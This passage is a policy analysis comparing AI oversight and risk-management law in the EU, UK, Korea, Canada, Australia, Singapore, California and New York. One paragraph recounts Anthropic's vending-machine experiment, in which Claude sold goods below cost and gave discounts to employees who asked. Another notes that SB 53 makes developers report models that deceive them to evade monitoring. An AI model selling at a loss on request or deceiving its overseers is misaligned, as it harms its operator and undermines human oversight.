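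Work on the standards is very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, records that the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that their boards then asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. By 21 October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published. The delay was one reason the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties. Those for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027.

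Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover how quickly a person has to react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

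The draft has a heading called "Testing for automation bias". If the final version keeps a real test, developers who follow the standard will have to do more than display a warning banner, and inspectors will have results to examine. The draft also covers the independence of reviewers in remote biometric identification, presumably so that the second person doesn't just repeat the first one's answer. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers record-keeping, including which events a system should log. An international standard on human oversight is also being prepared, and DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025.

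The people who write these standards have considerable power over what "effective" oversight will mean in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the responsible committee's members come largely from industry, and that few academics and civil society groups take part, often because they lack the resources. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

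The Commission's guidance has so far focused on which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission invited comments on its draft classification guidelines until 23 June 2026 and planned separate guidelines on the duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The retailer can therefore be fairly sure that its hiring tool is high-risk, but it has much less official guidance on what its recruiter should do.

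### Data protection law: a limit on decisions without people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

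The AI Act makes the recruiter's involvement a condition of using the tool, and her involvement does not change the tool's classification, whereas real involvement takes the decision outside the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR. That exemption gives an employer a motive to add a person who does as little as possible. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

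Courts can also treat a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could well extend to a CV score. If the recruiter rejects everyone below 60 with one click, the retailer will struggle to argue that she decided each of the 2,800 cases herself.

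Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify. The Act also relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions. A British employer now has more freedom to let software reject candidates on its own, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must still tell candidates about the decision and give them a way to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to strengthen these rules.

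Data protection law is broader in one respect because it applies to significant decisions in any sector, without a list of high-risk uses. But its duties fall on the organisation that decides how to use the personal data, here the retailer, so the software company has no equivalent of Article 14. The safeguards also depend largely on a rejected candidate asking for help. An inspector would want to see who reviewed the challenged cases, what they looked at and how often they changed the outcome.

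### Canada: human decisions above a threshold

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is an instruction from the Treasury Board to federal departments, so it does not bind private companies. Before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers determine the system's impact level, which ranges from level I, for decisions with little impact and easily reversible effects, to level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

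A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. If a department's hiring tool came under the directive, it could reject candidates by itself at level II, while an official would have to decide at level III.

This is much easier to check than "effective" oversight. An inspector needs the assessment, the level and evidence that an official made each decision. But a great deal depends on a questionnaire that the department fills in itself, and a small change in the score can remove the human from the decision altogether. The rule about final decisions also doesn't specify how carefully the official must read the file. The directive's separate staff training requirements make careful reading more likely but can't guarantee it.

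*Statement 10* of the Australian government's technical standard requires agencies to define the conditions that need human supervision, when the system should hand over control, and how authorised staff can intervene in time. Agencies must also identify situations in which a supervisor might become disengaged and design the system to attract her attention, a more specific requirement than any in Article 14. The hiring tool might, for instance, pause after 50 consecutive approvals and prompt the recruiter to explain the next one.

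### Singapore: the organisation chooses

Under the Singapore data protection authority's voluntary framework, the retailer would assess the probability and severity of harm itself. It would probably conclude that a wrongful rejection is fairly serious for the candidate and hard to undo once someone else has the job. The probability of a wrongful rejection depends on the tool's error rate, which the retailer may have to get from the developer. The retailer might then have a recruiter approve every rejection of a borderline candidate and let the tool automatically reject applicants who lack a legally required licence.

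Singapore's approach can treat two stages of the same process differently, whereas the Canadian directive assigns one level to the whole system. But the framework gives no inspector the power to demand the retailer's reasoning, and an employer that judges the harm to candidates to be minor does not have to convince anyone else.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority's separate framework for AI agents, first published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. For example, a hiring agent might read CVs and schedule interviews freely, have no access to candidates' social media, and need approval before sending any rejection. The recruiter would then concentrate on a few important actions instead of trying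 to follow everything the agent does.

### AI agents and Article 14

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 is much better suited to conventional systems than to agents. A conventional hiring tool produces a score, which a person can reject. An agent that manages the whole recruitment process might filter candidates, write to them and choose how to check their credentials, taking thousands of small steps, perhaps with the help of other agents. It is unclear which of these steps a recruiter would override.

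An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which had its model Claude run an office vending machine, illustrates the difficulty. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The losses were trivial, but the failure lay in Claude's conduct over a month rather than in any single wrong output. A later version did substantially better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. An overseer who had watched it only at Anthropic would have expected too much of it at the newspaper.

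They focus their criticism on the powers to stop and reverse in paragraph 4. Kill-switches that shut a system down after certain events require somebody to anticipate those events, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Rollbacks require a safe earlier state, which may not exist after the agent has taken an irreversible action. The hiring agent cannot take back 2,800 rejections, and some of the candidates will have accepted other jobs by the time the retailer apologises.

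The point about kill-switches applies mainly to automatic ones. Article 14 calls for a stop button "or a similar procedure", and a recruiter can press a button when something looks wrong even if nobody predicted the problem. But she has to notice the problem first, which is unlikely if the agent works faster than she can read. Adding enough checkpoints for her to keep up would lose some of the time savings that made the retailer want an agent.

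The companies involved may also lack the necessary information. The retailer's supplier has probably built its agent on another company's general-purpose model, so it needs detailed knowledge of how that model behaves to explain the agent's limits and outputs to recruiters. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's disclosure duties for model developers are not detailed enough to provide this knowledge. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers recognises loss of control as a systemic risk but gives little concrete guidance on oversight protocols or emergency stops for agents.

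A supporter of Article 14 could accept most of this and draw a different conclusion. The article requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. If nobody can oversee a fully autonomous hiring agent, the natural reading is that its developer may not sell it for that purpose in the EU until the design changes. For example, the developer could make the agent hold every rejection for 48 hours so that a person can reverse it, or divide the process into stages with a human decision between them.

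That defence works for hiring, because employers can wait two days. It is less convincing for tasks where agents are used for their speed, and it does not address agents outside the high-risk list, to which Article 14 does not apply. Even for the hiring agent, much depends on whether the final standard treats "technical infeasibility" as a reason to redesign the product or as permission to review its decisions afterwards.

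## How an internal process principle becomes a legal duty

The principle that organisations should manage the risks of their AI is not enforceable as it stands. A legislator could turn it into a broad duty, such as managing the risks of every system, or a narrow one, such as testing a loan-screening model on 5,000 old applications before launch. The broad duty fits any company but gives an inspector little to check. An inspector could quickly check compliance with the narrow duty, but the law may have specified the wrong test.

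Most AI laws use management-based regulation, which requires an organisation to plan and run its own risk controls but does not prescribe them. A bank, for example, must have a plan for finding and reducing risks, but it chooses the tests. The law's effectiveness then depends heavily on who reads the plan and what they can demand if it is poor.

### Broad duties first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the law should be for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the leading edge of capability. The options range from requiring only that systems be safe and secure to requiring developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General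 requirements adapt better, and they suit a regulator who does not yet know what conduct would make a system safe.

They recommend that governments start mostly with high-level principles and make them compulsory for developers, unlike the principles on most governments' lists. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers follow them, and governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity. Some requirements could be precise from the start, and the whole approach should probably become more rule-based over time.

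The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and two critics of Korea's AI law would object to it for different reasons. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls for replacing "box-ticking paperwork" with performance standards and tests of whether systems achieve set outcomes. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained to the Korean government that companies could not tell which changes to a model would bring new duties. The table lists someone likely to reject each assumption.

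| Assumption | Likely critic | What the critic would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Campaigners who think the main harms are already well known | Specific bans and duties now |
| B. Many safety practices are at an early stage | ITIF, since performance standards need reliable tests | Measured results instead of plans |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Outside evaluators who want more access to models | Tests designed by outsiders |
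| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Opponents of AI-specific regulation, who trust reputation, competition and liability | Fewer duties of any kind |
| E. Regulators have limited expertise and information | Governments with strong technical institutes | Detailed rules written by those institutes |
| F. Regulators are better at assessing company practices than at writing detailed rules | Sceptics who expect companies to produce persuasive paperwork | Clear prohibitions that need little judgement |
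| G. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | BSA | Precise definitions before any duty starts |

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are contested. That doesn't follow for the assumption about market incentives, because someone who thinks the market already rewards safety will want neither rules nor principles.

Assumption E is awkward for the paper's own proposal because a regulator with little expertise or access to information cannot closely oversee anyone. The plan works only if governments build capacity soon after they impose the duties. If they do not fund that capacity, companies will interpret broad obligations for themselves, perhaps for years.

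Assumption G is plausible for a frontier developer with a large legal department, but much less so for a regional lender. The case for broad duties therefore doesn't automatically extend to the ordinary high-risk systems that most AI laws cover.

### Korea: five duties and four layers of text

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in one of the areas that the Act lists. These areas include employment and loan assessments, according to the research centre CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), so the bank's loan-screening system falls within a listed area.

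Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documentation. According to the law firm Baker Botts, which summarised the government's drafts of September 2025, a presidential decree implements the statutory duties, ministerial notices specify how to comply, and non-binding guidelines supply methods, checklists and examples. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government finalised the decree largely as drafted. The decree took effect on the same day as the Act.

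The duty of human supervision, for example, becomes more detailed at each layer. Article 34 requires that people manage and supervise high-impact AI. Under the decree, the company must publish those people's names and contact details on its website or at its premises. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* sets out the practical steps that the guidelines add. The developer should design criteria for when a person steps in and build error detection and an emergency stop. The bank should apply those criteria, keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system, and give its staff the means to override it.

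The 2025 drafts also called for rollback mechanisms. Eichen lists stopping, restarting and overriding in the final guidelines, but not rollback, so the ministry may have dropped it or may treat it as one option among several.

The guidelines divide the five duties between the software company and the bank roughly as follows.

| Duty | Software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Identify risks from design, data, training and testing; give the bank records of how it dealt with them | Identify risks among its own customers; update the list using complaints and incidents |
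| Explanation plan | Document how the system works, its limits and its training data | Decide who receives an explanation, when and how |
| User protection | Build defences against attack; test varied scenarios | Test in real conditions; take complaints; let customers object and seek redress |
| Human supervision | Design the intervention criteria and the emergency stop; train the bank | Apply the criteria; inspect the system periodically; keep the power to disable it |
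| Documentation | Record all these measures and keep the file for five years | The same |

Both companies must also designate people who are functionally independent of the development team to oversee risk management. This could be difficult for a start-up whose six employees all worked on the model.

If the software's developer has already dealt with risk management, explanation or user protection, and the bank has not materially changed the system, the bank may adopt the developer's measures. Eichen thinks the bank would still have to work them into its own procedures and add whatever its own customers require. It can never rely on the developer's human supervision or documentation. This distinction seems sensible, because a developer can test a model for all its clients at once but cannot supervise one bank's loan desk.

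Each company must publish the main points of its risk management and explanation plans, its user protection measures, and the named contacts. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) notes that the company may leave out trade secrets. The company gives the full file to the Ministry of Science and ICT only on request. A rejected applicant can find out whom to call and how to ask for an explanation, but cannot read the tests.

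Five years of records should be enough for most disputes about a loan, but their usefulness depends on what they contain, especially when AI agents carry out many steps in quick succession. Jeong Jun-hwa, of the National Assembly's research service, argued at a seminar in November that companies should keep records that would let someone reconstruct an accident (reported in Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A file showing only that the bank had a plan would not make that possible.

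### Two ways out of Article 34

A lender that builds its own loan-screening system may be able to argue that Article 34 does not apply to it. The Act covers companies that "provide" AI or provide products and services using it. At the same seminar, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that such a lender provides loans and uses the AI only internally. It could claim that it is neither a developer nor a user of AI in the legal sense, and so has no duties to applicants, including any duty to tell them that a machine assessed them.

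Kang asked the government to rule out this reading. Shin & Kim appear to reject it, since their example of a company that is both developer and deployer is one that develops generative AI and offers loan screening. Lee (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, says a company does not automatically fall under the Act when its employees use AI to summarise internal documents. That exclusion is reasonable for summaries that never affect a customer, but it would make little sense for a loan refusal. Until the ministry or a court settles the point, the argument for having no duties is strongest for the lender that knows most about its system.

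Human review is the other way a company can avoid the duties on high-impact systems. Before deployment, the company must assess and document whether its system is high-impact. Eichen explains that under the guidelines, a system generally does not qualify if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to qualify if the review is largely a formality. Other factors also count, such as whether the affected person can recover from the harm, and in some sectors human review makes no difference.

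The EU's classification does not depend on human review, but the Korean rule gives the bank a good reason to pay for it, because doing so may exempt the bank from all five duties. But a bank that is exempt from Article 34 is also exempt from the duty to keep inspecting its system. If its officers read every file carefully in January but only sign them by December, the system may have become high-impact without anyone at the bank noticing. The bank can ask the ministry to confirm the system's status, though the ministry's answer does not bind the courts.

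### Korean penalties and pending changes

According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), the ministry must issue a formal corrective order before it can fine a company for ignoring Article 34, and a bank that disobeys the order risks a fine of up to KRW 30 million. The law firm Cooley puts this at about US$21,000, which may well be less than the cost of writing the plans. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is a more serious deterrent.

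The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim understand the grace period to cover corrective orders too, while Eichen thinks the ministry can still issue them. But it is unlikely to issue many if it rarely investigates.

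Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that Korean civil society groups called the draft rules "virtually non-existent" in November 2025, while industry thought they would harm competitiveness. The ministry is still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and on companies' duties, and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

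Members of the National Assembly have proposed more rules. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would make companies define an AI agent's permissions in advance, and another would extend the high-impact category to systems that allocate work to employees. Korea's rules are becoming more specific over time, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended, but the country has postponed most of the close supervision that was supposed to come first.

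### The EU: risk management and quality management

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The developer must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update this assessment with what it learns after sale. It must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

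The developer must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose the company behind the loan software decides that approval rates for men and women with similar finances may differ by at most two percentage points. If testing shows a gap of four points, the company has to fix the model or explain the gap. But the Act does not set this limit, and a less careful company could have chosen five points. A regulator can challenge that choice only if it has enough expertise to know what a good system could achieve.

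Article 17 extends the duty from the product to the company by requiring the developer to have a quality management system, set out in written policies and procedures. The system must cover thirteen subjects, including the Article 9 risk management system, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Smaller companies can meet the requirement more simply, and a bank that develops its own AI system can satisfy most of it by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

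The EU therefore requires more of the software company than Korea does and less of the bank, which doesn't need its own risk management plan under the AI Act. Credit scoring is a partial exception, because Article 27 requires a deployer to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Korean companies need only make efforts to carry out a similar assessment.

For most listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the developer checks its own compliance and no outside body has to approve the system. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, twice as long as in Korea. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. These duties do not start for hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will assess a risk management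 file.

### Separate duties for frontier developers

The duties on hiring and lending depend on what a system does. A frontier model can do many things, so legislators have treated the amount of computation used to train it as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. Korea, California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

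| Law | Whom it covers | First incident report | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Article 32 | Advanced models of 10²⁶ operations or more that could have widespread, serious effects | 24 hours, under a draft notice | KRW 30 million, for disobeying an order | In force, with a grace period |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
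| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

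Under Article 32 of the Korean Act, a developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for handling incidents and send the results to the ministry. These duties apply only when all three conditions are met: the amount of computation, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen, the current guidelines say that a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess the risks, and that the company should repeat the assessment after each fix to see whether it worked. The company submits its documentation within three months of establishing that the model is covered.

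The proposed rules on incident reporting became much stricter between drafts. In September 2025, the ministry proposed a report within seven days of a serious incident. A later draft notice, which would be binding, would require a first report within 24 hours of learning about the incident, a report on the initial response within a further seven days, and a final report within 15 days of the first. The final report would have to explain the cause, the damage and how the company will prevent a recurrence.

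BSA asked the ministry in August 2026 to postpone this notice until a wider review of the Act had finished. Its members would bear the costs, so its objections deserve some caution, but two of them are good. The first is that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and pushes the total computation over the threshold would have to assess risks from the original training, about which it may know almost nothing. The original developer, whose model was below the threshold, would have no duties under Article 32.

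BSA also reasonably objects that if a company must report every risk that materialises, however minor, it has a motive to assess fewer risks. Any law that ties penalties or reporting to a company's own risk assessment could have this effect. BSA would limit reports to specific serious harms, such as deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. That would weaken the motive, but it would also exclude near misses, which often show where the next accident will happen.

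The EU relies on a code of practice, published in July 2025, to make its frontier duties more specific. In the code's safety and security chapter, developers commit to writing a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. They must consider four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and before release they give the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes their test results. They also commit to independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and to defining who within the company is responsible for each risk.

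Meta refused to sign the voluntary code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the underlying duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks are statutory, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies. The AI Office can also reject a framework that meets every formal requirement but leaves a serious risk unaddressed. It has begun to use its enforcement powers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

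California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year, but gives them more freedom over its content. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it governs these practices internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

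SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel through which staff who work on these risks can raise concerns. The incidents that developers must report include a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model deceiving them to evade control or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

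New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, went further than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and the ban was removed. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator. Federal action against state AI laws could still affect both statutes.

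Both state laws mainly hold companies to their own promises. Suppose a developer's framework states that it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, California's attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous. This is an advantage because proving danger is difficult and may be possible only after a disaster.

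The drawback is that developers have a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. A developer whose framework promises "appropriate external testing" faces much less legal risk than one whose framework names the tests and the pass mark. Publication may counteract this, because journalists, investors and rival companies can see which frameworks lack detail. An official with the power to reject weak frameworks would be a more reliable check. The EU has this power over frontier developers, but California's attorney general would struggle to use SB 53 against a company that faithfully follows a poor plan.

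### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can also ask an outside auditor to certify their internal processes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for these processes, which it calls an "AI management system". It requires a policy backed by senior management, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and correction of any problems those audits find. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation selects the ones it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

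The auditor checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it. For the bank, that could mean reading its risk assessments, interviewing the manager in charge and tracing a few complaints to see who dealt with them. An audit provides more assurance than a company's own word, and it can reveal that nobody has read a policy. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

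The certificate does not cover the quality of any particular model, so the auditor need not test whether the loan system treats women fairly or how often it refuses people who would have repaid. The bank also sets its own risk criteria and decides which parts of the organisation the audit covers. A certificate for its data science department may therefore leave out the loan desk, where staff decide whether to overrule the scores.

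Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove compliance with the law either. The EU commissioned a separate quality management standard for Article 17 of the AI Act because the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives. Under Korea's guidelines, a company may reuse its ISO/IEC 42001 documents when assessing effects on fundamental rights, but a certified company must still fulfil the five duties in Article 34 of Korea's AI Basic Act.

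## The case for few, flexible and non-statutory principles

Turning the two principles into enforceable duties takes a lot of text, and some of it, such as the EU's technical standards, is still unfinished. Some governments and many companies doubt that the effort is worthwhile. They prefer a few broad principles that existing regulators interpret for their own sectors, with new laws only where the need is proven. The British government defended this approach in detail in February 2024, and the US federal government has pursued a more aggressive version since 2025.

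People who hold this view object to prescribing human oversight or good management for every use of AI, and object more strongly to prescribing them by statute. They don't usually oppose either practice itself.

### Duplication of existing law

A British bank that uses AI to screen loan applications already has many duties. Equality law forbids it to discriminate, data protection law governs how it uses applicants' data, and financial regulators make it assign responsibilities to named senior managers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the existing rules that apply to AI. On this view, a principle about internal processes would duplicate what the bank already does. It might also confuse the bank if the financial and data protection regulators interpreted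 it differently.

Some regulators already have strong powers. The UK government pointed out in 2024 that the medicines regulator can require manufacturers to take unsafe medical devices off the market, and that serious breaches can lead to prosecution. A maker of diagnostic software therefore has good reason to test it, whether or not AI principles include testing.

The argument is weaker where no regulator can reach the company that caused the problem. The government's document illustrates this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from another British company. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, because a foreign developer trained the underlying model on biased employment data. Equality law would probably hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm knew the least about the model. The law could reach the supplier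 only in limited circumstances. Officials acknowledged that this could lead to harm and discourage companies from adopting AI.

Regulators also differ in how well they understand AI. The government asked 14 bodies, from the Bank of England to the schools inspectorate, to explain their approach to AI and say whether they had the skills for it. It offered regulators £10 million to improve those skills, or about £700,000 each if the 14 shared it equally. It also set up a central team to look for risks that fall between regulators' remits, and promised to review gaps in their powers. These measures were sensible but would have been unnecessary if existing law had covered everything.

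The government also applied the duplication argument inconsistently. It declined to add human rights to the list because regulators must already respect them, yet it kept fairness, which overlaps heavily with equality and data protection law. It must have kept fairness because a principle can be useful even when it overlaps with the law, for example by helping a regulator know what to look for. A human oversight principle could be useful in the same way.

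### Why context matters

A spam filter would be useless if somebody had to approve each decision. Its mistakes are usually minor, and users can check the junk folder. A surgical robot needs a surgeon who can take over within seconds, and even an emergency stop could be dangerous halfway through an incision. A single rule on human involvement would be too strict for the spam filter or too lax for the surgical robot.

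The British government therefore chose to regulate most AI according to its use. It argued that risk depends on where and how people use a system, and that regulators who know a sector can judge this best. The policy continued after the change of government in July 2024. In April 2026, Narayan wrote in a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that for the "vast majority" of systems, regulation should apply where organisations use them.

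Large technology companies have made the same case. The British government named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of its approach. In a 2023 submission to the US Commerce Department, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and recommended that a central technical agency advise the regulators of each sector. It argued that banking and healthcare raise different problems and need regulators with experience in each field. Companies have an interest in avoiding a powerful new regulator, but the point about expertise is sound, because someone who has spent years inspecting hospitals will ask better questions about a surgical robot than a generalist.

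Supporters of a human oversight principle can accept all of this, because a principle doesn't have to require the same thing everywhere. One of the five British principles is "*appropriate* transparency and explainability", which allows a spam filter to explain less than a medical device. Ministers could also have written "appropriate human oversight". The medicines regulator could then have required a surgeon at the controls, while the regulator responsible for email set no requirement for spam filters. The context argument is therefore a poor objection to a principle that regulators apply in proportion to the risk, though it is a good objection to a uniform rule, such as requiring a human signature on every decision.

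A principle flexible enough to let AI operate without any human involvement guarantees very little. Its main effect would be to make regulators consider whether human involvement is needed, which is useful only if they would otherwise overlook the question.

The better argument for omitting human oversight is that lists of principles tend to grow. Respondents to the 2023 consultation asked for at least seven additions, including sustainability, data quality and education. Accepting them all would have more than doubled the list, and each principle would probably have received less attention. Supporters of human oversight therefore have to show that it is both a good idea and more deserving of a place than the other candidates.

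### Burdens on small firms, and judging outcomes

Process rules have fixed costs. A bank with a compliance department can add an AI risk assessment to its existing work, but a start-up with six employees may have to take an engineer off the product to write one. If the assessment takes three weeks, that is a much larger share of the start-up's annual working time than of the bank's. A rule that is the same for everyone can therefore give large companies an advantage over new competitors.

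Rules can also go out of date. The government warned in 2024 that binding measures introduced too soon might fail to address the risks, become outdated quickly or stifle innovation. For example, any law for the most capable models needs a way to identify them, and officials thought that computing power and test results together would work "at least for the time being". They proposed thresholds that could change with the technology, because a number fixed in statute might soon cover ordinary products or miss dangerous ones.

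Some opponents of process rules want regulators to judge outcomes instead. One lender might have a 200-page risk file and a system that refuses women more often than men with the same finances, while another has a four-page file and treats both groups alike. An inspector who checks paperwork may prefer the first lender, but one who checks lending decisions will prefer the second. Judging outcomes also leaves companies free to find cheaper ways of achieving them.

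This argument is strong for lending, because a regulator can compare thousands of decisions. But it can do so only if the lender has recorded the applicants' circumstances, the scores and the results, so judging outcomes still requires some internal processes. The approach also works badly for rare and severe harms, because a regulator can't wait until a model has helped someone make a biological weapon before deciding whether its developer was careful enough.

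The argument about small firms applies mostly to legal obligations. A non-binding principle costs a start-up little, and legislators can give small companies simpler duties or exempt them, as the EU and California have partly done. Flexibility also has drawbacks. Some respondents told the government that they didn't know how its framework would develop or when, and a small company with no lawyers would find this hard to predict.

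### Why Britain started without a statute

The British decision to keep the principles non-statutory was meant to be provisional. The government originally planned to let regulators apply them for a while, review the results, and then introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. In February 2024, ministers said that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while they built the framework, and that they would decide on the duty after reviewing the regulators' plans and powers.

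There was a reasonable case for this order. A duty to have regard to five new principles would have been of little use to a regulator that had no AI specialists and did not know whether its powers covered the relevant companies. But ministers set no date for returning to the duty they had postponed.

The government made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can sell the same model for use in thousands of products, including those used in hospitals and recruitment, so a single flaw can cause harm across the economy. Officials admitted that these models do not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator", and that many regulators would struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train them. They also accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. They expected every country to want some binding requirements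 eventually.

This concession was significant because even the main official defence of sector-based regulation did not cover frontier developers. The dispute over these companies was about when to legislate and what to require of them.

### British policy in late 2026

Two and a half years later, ministers were still reluctant to legislate. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". At the Labour Party conference he argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal.

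This stretches the duplication argument much too far. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal position. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners. A company that paid for all its data could therefore train a dangerous model without breaking copyright law. A British ban on training would also not affect models trained abroad and used in Britain.

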